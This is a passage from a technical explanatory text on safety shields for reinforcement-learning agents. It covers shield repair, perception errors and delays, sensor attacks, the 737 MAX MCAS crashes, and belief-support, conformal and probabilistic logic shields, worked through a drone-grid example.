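The starting interval counts as much as ten observations, but its weight can fall to five if the data contradict it. With a starting interval of 1% to 99%, two gusts in 50 flights give a range of 3.5% to 19.8%, and 60 gusts in 1,500 flights give 4.0% to 4.6%. The second range is much narrower than the 95% confidence interval for the same data, 3.1% to 5.1%. The rule approaches the true probability in the long run, but it gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

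The method also assumes that the probabilities don't change. If the drone meets ten gusts in 100 winter flights after those 1,500 in summer, the combined rate rises only from 4% to 4.4%.

The shield has to let the agent collect data about actions that it would normally block, so on 5% of steps the agent picks at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. An episode of 100 steps will almost certainly include at least one such random choice. When the researchers limited this exploration to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

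Frequent updates did not reliably improve safety. In the aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield changed every 250 episodes and in 7.0% when it changed every 2,000. In the gravity well task, updating every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 raised the unsafe share from zero to 8.2%, but it also raised the average reward from −2.32 to 12.92. These figures are averages over 100 repetitions. An update can also disrupt learning, because it changes which actions the agent can choose. In three environments, the reward dropped after the first update and recovered only as the policy adapted.

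### Rewriting a broken assumption

If the environment does something that the model excludes, updating its probabilities is not enough. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write the shield's specification as a list of assumptions about the environment and a list of guarantees that the system must keep. When a checker detects an event that breaks an assumption, the system pauses the agent and loosens the assumptions until they allow the event. If no controller could keep all the guarantees under the new assumptions, the system loosens the guarantees too. Finally, it computes a new shield.

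One of their test cases is a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do in the test, the two rules conflict. The repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane.

With the adaptive shield, the agent followed the repaired rules in every test episode. With a fixed shield that enforced both original rules, it succeeded throughout training but failed in every test episode. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also always followed them, but its average reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the adaptive agent.

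The perfect score measures compliance with the weaker rules, which allow the water to keep rising while methane is present. To guarantee that the pump can eventually clear the water, the researchers had to also assume that methane-free periods keep recurring. If that assumption is false, the mine can flood without violating the repaired safety rules. In their other test, based on the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen starts to run out twice as fast as the model assumes. The system kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and gave up only the rescues that had become impossible.

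Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits everything observed so far and that some controller can satisfy it, but the next unexpected observation may not fit. The repair also takes time, and they warn that it can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. This delay matters more for a drone in a gust, which has to act before the new shield is ready, than for a mine pump, which may be able to wait.

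## What happens when the shield misreads the state?

A shield with a perfect model can still approve a fatal action if it misreads the state. Most of the shields described so far are perfect-perception shields, which assume the reported state is the true one. Such a shield is in effect a table of the permitted actions for each state, and a misreading makes it use the wrong row.

Suppose the drone is in 3A, but its camera system reports 2A, one cell further west. Flying east from 2A leads to 3A or, with the wind, to 3B. If both cells are in the winning region, the shield permits the move. But the drone is actually in 3A, so flying east takes it to 4A or 4B, and 4A is outside the winning region. In 4A, no action rules out a crash, even if the next reading is correct. A worse misreading would be 3B when the drone is in 4B. If the shield then permits flying east, the drone will hit the building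 at 5B unless a gust carries it past.

The opposite error blocks a safe action. If the drone is in 2A and the reading is 3A, the shield forbids the flight east, which usually only causes a delay. But a post-shield must also replace the blocked action, and the replacement may be harmful. Suppose the drone is in 4B, just west of the building, and the agent chooses to fly west, which is safe. The position reading is wrongly 6B, on the other side of the building, where flying west would cause a crash. The shield therefore blocks the move and sends the drone east, into the building.

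When the shield misreads the state, the agent's own learned caution may not help much. An agent that relies on the same camera as the shield gets the same false position at the same moment.

### How often does a misreading do harm?

Call an approval harmful if the shield approves an action for the reported state that it would have blocked in the true state. To find how often this happens, write d(s) for the share of steps that the drone spends in true state s, and C(r | s) for the probability that the reading is r when the true state is s. Let h(s, r) be 1 if the action chosen after reading r is approved for r but unsafe in s, and 0 otherwise. The rate of harmful approvals per step is then

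H = Σ over s and r of d(s) · C(r | s) · h(s, r).

Correct readings add nothing to the sum, so H can't exceed the rate of misreadings. H can be far lower than that rate, because a misreading is harmless if the chosen action is also safe in the true state.

Suppose three cameras each identify a drone's cell correctly on 98% of its steps. The drone spends 10% of its steps in cell 3A and flies east whenever the reading is 2A.

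- The first camera's only mistake is to confuse two cells in open air, where the shield permits the same actions. H is zero.
- The second reports the cell to the west on 2% of steps, wherever the drone is. If 3A is the only cell on the route where this matters, H is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or two harmful approvals in 1,000 steps.
- The third is right everywhere except in 3A, which it reports as 2A on 20% of visits. H is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 20 in 1,000 steps.

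H counts harmful approvals rather than crashes, and some harmful approvals are much more likely than others to lead to a crash. With a 5% chance of a gust, a drone that wrongly flies east from 3A and then tries to fly north from 4A crashes about 5% of the time, while one that wrongly flies east from 4B crashes 95% of the time.

The 98% accuracy must also hold for the mix of cells the drone visits. Suppose engineers test a camera equally often in each of 25 cells, and it misreads 3A half the time but makes no other mistakes. It is right 98% of the time in the test. If the drone then spends 40% of its steps in 3A, the camera is wrong on one step in five.

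The table of values C(r | s) is called a confusion matrix, and engineers can estimate it by running the perception system on labelled images. Scarbro and colleagues did this for a simulated taxiing task in which a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft. A neural network classified each camera image into one of five distances from the centreline and one of three headings, giving 15 possible states. The researchers put the network's error rates into a model of the robot's motion. They then used a program called a model checker to calculate the exact probability, under that model, that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

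One of the shields they examined assumed perfect perception. It permitted at least one action in every state, but the robot could still fail, and the probability of failure rose with the length of the run, up to the 30 steps they considered. Their bound on the risk of a whole run doesn't apply here because it assumes that the shield has the true state. The robot generally failed less often with shields that accounted for perception errors.

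### Isolated and persistent errors

H is an average, and two systems with the same average can behave very differently over a mission. Suppose first that each reading is wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The probability of at least one misreading in 100 steps is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose the camera reads every state correctly in clear weather and incorrectly in fog, and that fog covers 2% of missions from start to finish. Average accuracy is again 98%, but only 2% of missions contain any misreading. The table compares the two cases for missions of 100 steps.

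| Event during the mission | Independent errors | Fog on 2% of missions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one misreading | 87% | 2% |
| At least two in a row | 3.8% | 2% |
| At least three in a row | 0.08% | 2% |

Independent errors are more dangerous than fog if a single misreading can cause a crash, as at 4B, but fog is more dangerous if the drone can recover from one or two misreadings. A designer who knows only the average accuracy can't tell which problem the drone has.

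Repeated measurement works well against independent errors. If the drone takes three pictures at each step and accepts the majority reading, the result is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong. The error rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the probability of any misreading in 100 steps falls from 87% to about 11%. In fog, however, all three readings are wrong, and taking a hundred pictures would not help. Averaging also fails to correct a sensor that always reads 20 degrees too high, because the average is 20 degrees too high as well.

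Persistent errors can also be harder to notice. If the reported position jumps three cells in one step, a monitor that compares readings with the model will raise an alarm, because the drone can't move that far. But if a misaligned camera always reports the cell to the west of the drone, the reported position still moves as a real drone would. The monitor can't detect the error until the drone reaches a wall or a gust where, according to the reported position, there shouldn't be one.

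A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a camera fails in fog, radar may still work, but a second camera of the same type probably won't. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third sensor makes it possible to reject the faulty reading by majority vote.

A designer could add sensor failure to the shield's model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving such failures a probability, since ignoring them is too optimistic and assuming that sensors always fail would make the shield useless. But the model also has to include how long a failure lasts. If it gives each reading an independent 2% chance of being bad, it puts the chance of ten bad readings in a row at about one in a hundred thousand trillion, even though fog makes such a run certain.

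### Readings that arrive late

Unlike a false reading, a late reading was correct when the sensor took it, so a shield built for a known worst-case delay can allow for whatever may have happened since. In the driving experiments by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a pedestrian can move one metre in half a second. If the latest observation is a second and a half old, the pedestrian may be up to three metres from the observed position, and the car has to be safe for every position within that distance.

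When observations arrive late, the shield has to account for the next one being late too. If it permits any action that an ordinary shield would allow in every possible state, it can run out of safe actions. Suppose the drone may be in either of two cells and flying north is permitted in both. After that flight, it may be in either of two other cells. If only west is safe in one and only east is safe in the other, the shield can't approve any action.

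Cano Córdoba and colleagues do this by solving the safety game first with no delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, up to the longest delay δ that the designer expects. If the agent can't stay safe from a state with a short delay, it can't with a longer one either, so the algorithm removes that state before the next round. The finished shield looks up the last known state together with the δ actions taken since, and approves the next action only if it is part of a strategy that stays safe under that delay. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the delay, but removing states early makes the method much faster in practice.

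When the shield has to replace an action, it scores each alternative by averaging over the states the system might be in. The score can be either the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state or the longest delay under which the system could still be kept safe. The two scores mostly led to the same choice, and the first takes less computing.

The researchers measured how this protection affects performance on a small grid where a robot collects treasure while a child chases it. With no delay, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened 90.9 times. With a three-step delay and a shield built for it, the robot collected 26.8 treasures and the shield intervened 122 times. In the driving tests, shields for longer delays switched on and off several times during one approach to a junction, because they guarded against worst cases that then didn't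 happen. The tests compare shields built for different delays, so the results give little indication of how many accidents an ordinary shield would have allowed.

Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), covers both pre-shields and post-shields. Both versions divide time into fixed steps. Larsen and Zimmermann study continuous time in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025). They consider commands that take effect late rather than observations that arrive late, but earlier work had argued that the two problems are equivalent when time moves in steps.

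In their example, a box on a conveyor belt spends 8 to 10 seconds at each of four stations, and a piston must push it off at the fourth. The controller can order a push that happens 22 seconds later. If it gives the order when the box reaches the second station, the push always succeeds, because the box arrives at the fourth station after at most 20 seconds and leaves after at least 24. A little more uncertainty about timing can make the problem impossible to solve. If the box may spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, it could leave the fourth station after 18 seconds or not arrive there until 20, and no strategy works.

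Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such problems if there is no limit on how many commands can be waiting to take effect. With a limit, they reduce the problem to one that existing software can handle, although the running time may be doubly exponential.

The shield by Cano Córdoba and colleagues also needs observations to arrive in order, which a network may not guarantee. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) presents an agent that combines observations, in whatever order they arrive, into a belief about the current state. When it trained with widely varying delays, its performance dropped only slightly under delays longer than those in training. However, performance here means reward, and the method includes no shield. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, suggests combining such agents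 with a separate safety filter when several agents share a system.

Even with instant observations, a shield can act too late if it checks too rarely. Designers usually assume that it checks continuously or at a fixed rate. *CIPS* (2026) instead calculates the longest gap between checks that still preserves a safety guarantee in continuous time.

### Tampering with the sensors

Random errors are often harmless, but an attacker can choose harmful ones. Someone who could make 3A look like 2A would cause a harmful approval whenever the drone was in 3A and flew east as expected. One such error might be enough, so the camera could be right on 99 steps out of 100 and its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

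Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested how much damage small changes to sensor readings can do when the attacker has no access to a controller's internal workings. They attacked neural networks trained to earn reward while respecting safety limits, rather than formally computed shields. The driving controller also had a filter that restricted its speed.

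The researchers tested attacks on four simulated tasks with cars and drones and on one simulated road, with three limits on the size of the changes in each. For every combination of task and limit, they recorded the reward and the safety cost, a running count of violations. When episodes differed in length, they also reported violations per step, because an attack that ends an episode early by causing a crash can produce a low total. In 12 of the 15 combinations, their attack caused a higher safety cost than every other attack with equally little access. In 7 of those 12, it also caused a higher safety cost than attacks that had access to the controller's own estimates of reward and cost. They note that attacks in earlier studies caused safety violations without lowering the reward, so an operator who watches only performance may not notice.

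One defence, which trains the controller to choose nearly the same action when its observation changes slightly, reduced the safety cost under attack. Training on attacked observations gave inconsistent protection, as did contaminating the recorded data that an attacker might learn from.

These results don't show how a formal shield would perform, but a shield that assumes perfect perception has an obvious weak point near the border between two cells, where a tiny change in the measured position changes the reported cell and, with it, the whole list of permitted actions. Training can't smooth this out, because the list is calculated rather than learned. To stay safe under attack, the shield would have to approve only actions that are safe in every state the system could be in, given the largest change an attacker could make to the measurement.

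### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed after an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that MCAS acted during manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle passed a threshold, it tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The pilots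 could reverse this with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

The left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the Lion Air flight. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it. Because the error was persistent, averaging the left sensor's readings over time would not have removed it. After the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB concluded that an impact, probably with a bird, had broken off the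 sensor's vane.

Boeing had relied on the pilots as the backup. In its simulator tests, it moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the false reading that would trigger MCAS. In the real flights, that reading also set off a stall warning and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, so the fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault but switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely.

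The Indonesian investigators listed the single sensor as one of nine contributing factors, along with poor training, maintenance and communication between the pilots. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause of the second crash, while the NTSB wanted them to include the crew's handling of the emergency as well.

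The MCAS failure resembles the one at 4B, where a post-shield replaces a safe action with a harmful one. A false reading indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall when it was not, and MCAS gave a command that would have suited the reported state. MCAS was not a shield, however. It compared a measurement with a threshold instead of checking actions against a formal model, and it added its own commands to those of human pilots instead of filtering a learning agent's choices. It also had no theorem covering what it did.

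The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, reviewed the aircraft and listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA's deputy head told Congress that the planned correction was for MCAS to read both sensors and not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. This check would have disabled MCAS on both flights, but it would not detect two sensors with the same error. A shield that switched itself off in this way would leave the learning agent in control, rather than trained pilots.

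## Can a shield protect every state the system might be in?

A shield can keep a set of candidate states, rather than rely on a single reported one, and approve an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the drone may be in 2A or 3A, the shield blocks the flight east because it is unsafe from 3A. The set has to be large enough to contain the true state but small enough to leave the agent some allowed actions. Carr and colleagues use a model to work out which states are possible, while Scarbro and colleagues use labelled images to decide which are plausible.

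### Two corridors that look alike

Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors, J or K, and doesn't know which. Each corridor has three cells. The robot's camera shows plain walls in cell 1 and a doorway on each side in cell 2. In corridor J, the left doorway opens onto a staircase and the right one onto a storeroom. In corridor K, the staircase is on the right and the storeroom on the left. Cell 3 has a red sign in J and a green sign in K. The robot can stay, drive one cell forward or back, or turn into a doorway. If its wheels slip when it drives, it doesn't move.

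The belief support at the start is {J1, K1}. After an action a and an observation z, the shield replaces the current set B with

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 },

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. In other words, it collects every state that the action could lead to from any candidate, then removes those that could not have produced the observation. After driving forward from {J1, K1}, the robot may be in J1, J2, K1 or K2. If the camera sees two doorways, J1 and K1 drop out and {J2, K2} remains.

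The shield now blocks both doorways, because each leads to the staircase in one of the corridors. It permits driving forward, since every set that could follow is safe: {J2, K2} if the wheels slip, {J3} if the robot sees a red sign and {K3} if it sees a green one. After a red sign, the robot can drive back to J2 and turn right into the storeroom.

As with delayed observations, the shield can't just check each candidate state separately. Suppose a robot in cell 2 has to turn into one of the doorways. No action is then safe in both J2 and K2, so the shield keeps the robot in cell 1.

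### Safety while learning

The number of possible sets of states doubles with every additional state, and computing a winning policy for a POMDP takes exponential time in the worst case. Carr and colleagues still computed all the shields for their six grid tasks within a few minutes, using a logic solver. The shield for a task with 331 states took 19 seconds.

Agents that kept the shield on during and after learning never violated the safety specification. Giving some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input often helped them learn faster, but they still took unsafe actions, because an agent can't tell where its next action may lead from a list of possible current states.

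In one task, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It can observe only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. An unshielded agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded agent choosing at random from the permitted actions reached the exit after about 47.

An agent can also act to shrink the set of states the system might be in. In the task with the faster robot, the agent sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked moves south and east because the other robot might have been there, and the agent scanned to narrow down that robot's location.

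The shields and the simulated tasks came from the same models, so these experiments show that the method works when its model is right. They don't test what happens when the model leaves out an observation.

### One unlisted misreading

The belief support always contains the true state if three conditions hold: the starting set contains the initial state, the model includes every real transition, and the model lists every observation that each state can produce. No update can then remove the true state. Carr and colleagues assume the third condition in their theorems.

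Suppose the robot is in J3, and in dim light its camera reports the red sign as green. If the model doesn't include this mistake, the update leaves only K3. The robot drives back to cell 2 and sees two doorways, as it would in K2. The shield then permits the left doorway, which leads to the storeroom in corridor K but to the staircase in corridor J, where the robot is.

The camera was wrong only once. A perfect-perception shield would recover at the next correct reading, but a belief-support shield derives each set of possible states from the previous one, so losing the true state can affect every later decision. If the set becomes empty, the operator knows that something in the model is wrong, but the shield needs a fallback. This would have happened if the robot had stayed in J3 and taken another picture that showed a red sign, because no state in the model would have been consistent with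 both pictures.

The designer can prevent this by listing the misreading. Listing too many observations only makes the sets larger, so it doesn't make the robot less safe. But if the model allows either sign to occasionally look like the other, the shield can't determine which corridor the robot is in from any number of pictures. Even after a hundred pictures of a red sign, K3 remains possible, and the shield never opens either doorway. This is true whether the camera confuses the signs once in ten pictures or once in a million.

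Protecting every state the system might be in is very difficult with neural networks, which can occasionally give an image almost any label. On a taxiing benchmark in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the belief-support shield had no winning set.

### Calibrating a set of candidates

Conformal prediction builds a set of states the system might be in without needing a list of possible misreadings. It takes a classifier that gives each state a probability, and uses labelled examples to choose the cutoff below which a state is left out of the set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the version that Scarbro and colleagues use.

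Suppose engineers take 19 pictures from the drone at known positions, none of which the classifier saw in training. For each picture, they subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true cell from 1. The result is the picture's score. If the true cell got 70%, the score is 0.3, and a high score means that the classifier was badly wrong. The engineers then sort the n scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position

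k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of misses they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% confidence, α is 0.1 and k is 18. If the 18th score is 0.85, the set for any future picture contains every cell to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15.

This works because a new picture from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 old ones, so it has a 90% chance of landing in one of the lowest 18. If it does, its score is at most 0.85, so the classifier gave the true cell at least 0.15 and that cell is in the set. The argument holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier needs large sets.

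Now suppose the drone takes a picture and the classifier gives 60% to 2A, 25% to 3A, 10% to 4A and 5% to all other cells together. A perfect-perception shield would accept 2A and permit the flight east. The conformal prediction set is {2A, 3A}, and the conformal shield permits only the actions that a perfect-perception shield would permit in both cells:

permitted(C) = ⋂ permitted(s), over all states s in the set C.

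It therefore blocks the flight east, but still allows any action that is permitted in both cells.

For 95% confidence, k is 19, so the cut-off is the highest score. If the cut-off is 0.92, the set contains every cell with a probability of at least 0.08, which adds 4A. Because 4A lies outside the winning region, an absolute shield permits nothing there, so the intersection is empty and the drone has no permitted action. For 99% confidence, k is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the method must include every cell. The engineers need at least 99 pictures before it can exclude any.

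With this type of score, the set can also be empty. If the classifier gives ten cells 10% each, none reaches 0.15. The intersection rule, taken literally, then permits every action when the classifier is least certain, so a designer has to treat an empty set as a warning instead.

### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the conformal shield on their simulated taxiing task. They collected 5,500 images with the robot at random positions on the taxiway. They used 60% of these to train the network, 10% to tune it, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The robot could go straight, left or right, and it carried out the chosen action 90% of the time. The underlying shield permitted an action if the risk of failure within five steps was at most 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the setting.

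For each of the 15 true states, the researchers counted how often the network produced each prediction set on the test images. They added these frequencies to the model of the robot and calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. They did this for an agent that always took the worst permitted action, one that chose at random and one that took the safest.

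The experiments compared confidence levels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995. Higher confidence produced larger sets of possible states, which lowered the probability of failure but made the robot more likely to get stuck. At 0.95, the robot rarely got stuck and was more likely to complete a run than with a perfect-perception shield. At the two higher levels, it got stuck so often that it was less likely to complete a run than with that shield. Stricter risk thresholds also made it get stuck more often.

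Failure rates are lower at high confidence partly because each run ended when the robot got stuck, which ruled out later failures. A real system would still have to do something after getting stuck, and stopping on a taxiway may or may not be safe.

The test set was also small for confidence levels this high, with 825 images, or an average of 55 per state. A misreading that affects 1% of a state's images has a 58% chance of being absent from a sample of 55, and the model checker would then treat it as impossible. The model also draws each prediction set independently given the true state, so it can't represent fog that spoils every image in a run. The calculations are exact for the model, but they are weak evidence about rare or persistent errors.

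### What the confidence level promises

A confidence level of 95% means that the set contains the true state for 95% of images on average. It doesn't mean that this is true in every state. Suppose the calibration images come equally often from 15 states. If the set always contains the true state in 14 of them but only 25% of the time in the last one, the average is

(14 × 1 + 0.25) / 15 = 0.95.

The network may therefore be unreliable in the state where a mistake is most dangerous. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score described above tends to miss the true label too often in hard cases and to be too cautious in easy ones. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) also warns that coverage can differ greatly between subgroups even when average coverage is right.

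Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for every individual image are impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Engineers can get a guarantee for each state by calibrating each one separately, but this takes more data. The 825 calibration images in the taxiing study average 55 per state, which is enough for separate 95% guarantees, which need at least 19 images each, but not for 99% guarantees, which need 99. Even a separate guarantee is an average over all the images from a state, and performance may be much worse on images taken in bad weather.

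The confidence level also applies to one image at a time. The table shows how misses add up over a 30-step run if they are independent.

| Confidence per image | Fewest calibration images needed | Probability of at least one miss in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 79% |
| 99% | 99 | 26% |
| 99.5% | 199 | 14% |

As with ordinary misreadings, many misses may be harmless, but the harmful ones may be concentrated in the steps where the agent acts. If the shield approves an action on only half of all steps, and every miss occurs on one of those steps, a 5% miss rate overall is a 10% miss rate on the steps where the agent acts.

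### The shield changes the data

The calibration argument requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. More precisely, the images must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A shield can break this condition because it changes which actions the agent takes and therefore which states the agent visits.

In the example with 15 states, average coverage falls from 95% to 70% if the shield makes the robot spend 40% of its steps in the difficult state. If the shield keeps the robot out of that state, coverage rises to 100%. The original calibration doesn't show which will happen. Coverage is even harder to predict with a learning agent, because its policy keeps changing during training even if the shield stays the same.

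*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* distinguishes this kind of change, which it calls control-based shift, from deployment shift, in which a state's error rates change. Control-based shift occurs when the robot visits the difficult state more often, for example, while deployment shift occurs when fog makes the camera less accurate in every state. Calibrating each state separately protects against control-based shift, because a guarantee that holds in each state also holds for any mix of states, but it doesn't protect against deployment shift such as fog.

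The two can be hard to separate when a state covers a range of positions, because a shield that pushes the robot towards one edge of that range changes the images that come from that state. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes this point about errors in predicting how others will move. Its method divides the states into small regions and widens the error bounds, on the assumption that errors change only gradually within each region.

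Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest calibrating on data from an unshielded agent, building the shield, collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the data again. They leave it to future work to find out whether the procedure leads to a guarantee.

They hope to prove only that, at each step, with probability at least 1 − α, an action the shield approves would have a risk of at most λ if the agent had perfect perception from then on and acted as safely as possible. They haven't proved this for the conformal shield, and they leave a bound on the risk of a whole run to future work.

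Researchers have made more progress on a similar problem, in which a robot must predict how people or other vehicles will move. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a robot that calibrates its predictions while using an ordinary controller and then adds a safety margin. The people or vehicles around it react to its more cautious behaviour, so the calibration data no longer describe how they move. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and change the plan in stages. At each stage, they calibrate on data from the current plan and calculate how much the next plan could change the behaviour of those around the robot.

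Suppose a pedestrian stays within 1.2 metres of the predicted path on 95% of runs. If the car's next plan can change the pedestrian's position by at most 0.3 metres, the car allows for 1.5 metres. This extra margin gives a guarantee at every stage, but it requires a safe initial plan and a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar correction.

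It isn't obvious how to find such a limit for a camera, because a small change in the robot's position can completely change a neural network's output. Another approach gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble what the system will encounter under its new policy. This requires estimating how much more or less likely each example has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that practical use has been limited because such quantities are hard to calculate, especially for high-dimensional data.

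### What each method needs to know

Scarbro and colleagues designed their shield partly to avoid modelling how a camera produces images, which they consider infeasible for a task like taxiing. They also object that existing POMDP shields are built to prevent violations forever, while in many systems a violation is certain to happen eventually. Carr and colleagues note that belief-support shields can also work over a limited number of steps, but these shields still require a complete list of observations.

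| | Belief-support shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system's movement | Every possible transition, without probabilities | Enough to build a perfect-perception shield, including probabilities if it accepts some risk |
| Knowledge of perception | Every observation that each state can produce | Labelled images from the conditions of use |
| Use of earlier observations | Yes | No |
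| Use of probabilities | No | Only to decide which states enter the set |
| Promise about the true state | Always in the set, if the model is complete | In the set for a chosen share of images, on average |
| After losing the true state | The error can persist | The next image may correct it |

The conformal shield computes each set from the current image alone, so the set may include a cell that the drone could not have reached since the previous image. Deleting such cells would leave the agent more actions, but whether a set contains the true state would then also depend on the earlier sets, as it does in a belief support. At 95% confidence and with independent misses, the chance that all the sets in a 30-step run contain the true state is only 21%.

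The conformal shield also doesn't account for future uncertainty about the state. In the version of the corridors where the robot can't stop in cell 2, the shield would let it drive forward, because that is safe in both J1 and K1. If the next prediction set is {J2, K2}, the shield can't approve any action.

Under both methods, the shield blocks an action if it is unsafe in even one candidate state. The conformal shield drops very unlikely states but treats all the states left in the set equally. If the drone is 84% likely to be in 2A and 16% likely to be in 3A, the shield blocks the flight east just as it would if the percentages were reversed.

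## Can a shield weigh how likely each state is?

If the drone is 84% likely to be in 2A, where it can safely fly east, and 16% likely to be in 3A, where it can't, a shield can use these percentages in two ways. It can make flying east less likely without forbidding it, or permit it only if 84% is above a chosen threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses the first approach. A more recent method sets a threshold and also allows for errors in the percentages.

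### Making risky actions less likely

Learning agents often choose actions at random, with some probability for each. A probabilistic logic shield adjusts those probabilities using a small logic program that combines hand-written safety rules with sensor readings, which are also expressed as probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' example, a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating therefore causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28.

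Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and P(safe | s, a) for the program's estimate that a is safe there. The shield replaces π with

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a), summed over all actions, is the probability that the agent's original choice is safe. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

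Suppose the car can only accelerate or brake, the agent is equally likely to do either, and braking is always safe. Before reweighting, the agent's choice is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. After reweighting, the car accelerates with probability 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22 and brakes with probability 0.78, so the probability of a safe choice rises to about 0.84.

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers the probability of a safe choice. If X is the estimated safety of the action the agent picks before reweighting, the original probability is the mean of X. Reweighting changes it to the mean of X² divided by the mean of X, an increase equal to the variance of X divided by the mean of X. Reweighting therefore helps most when the agent is undecided between actions with very different risks, and changes nothing when every action is equally risky.

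It also does little to restrain an agent that strongly prefers a dangerous action. If the agent accelerates 99% of the time, the shielded car still accelerates 97% of the time, and the probability of a safe choice rises only from 28.7% to 30.5%. An ordinary probabilistic shield with a risk threshold of 5% would have blocked acceleration in both cases.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) points out that these shields occasionally allow unsafe actions and improve safety in expectation, not at every step. The shield rules out an action completely only if the program assigns it zero probability of being safe. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) distinguishes encouraging an agent to comply with a rule from enforcing the rule, and reweighting falls between the two. In return, the agent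 always has an action available unless every action has zero probability of being safe.

Reweighting also makes training easier. Unlike the ordinary shields in the Snake experiments, a probabilistic logic shield calculates the risk of every available action, so the agent can learn from the risks of actions it never takes. Yang and colleagues add a training penalty of −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as the policy becomes riskier. Penalty weights between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best with noisy sensors, while a weight of 5 reduced the reward and led to more violations than a weight of 1.

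### Games with noisy sensors

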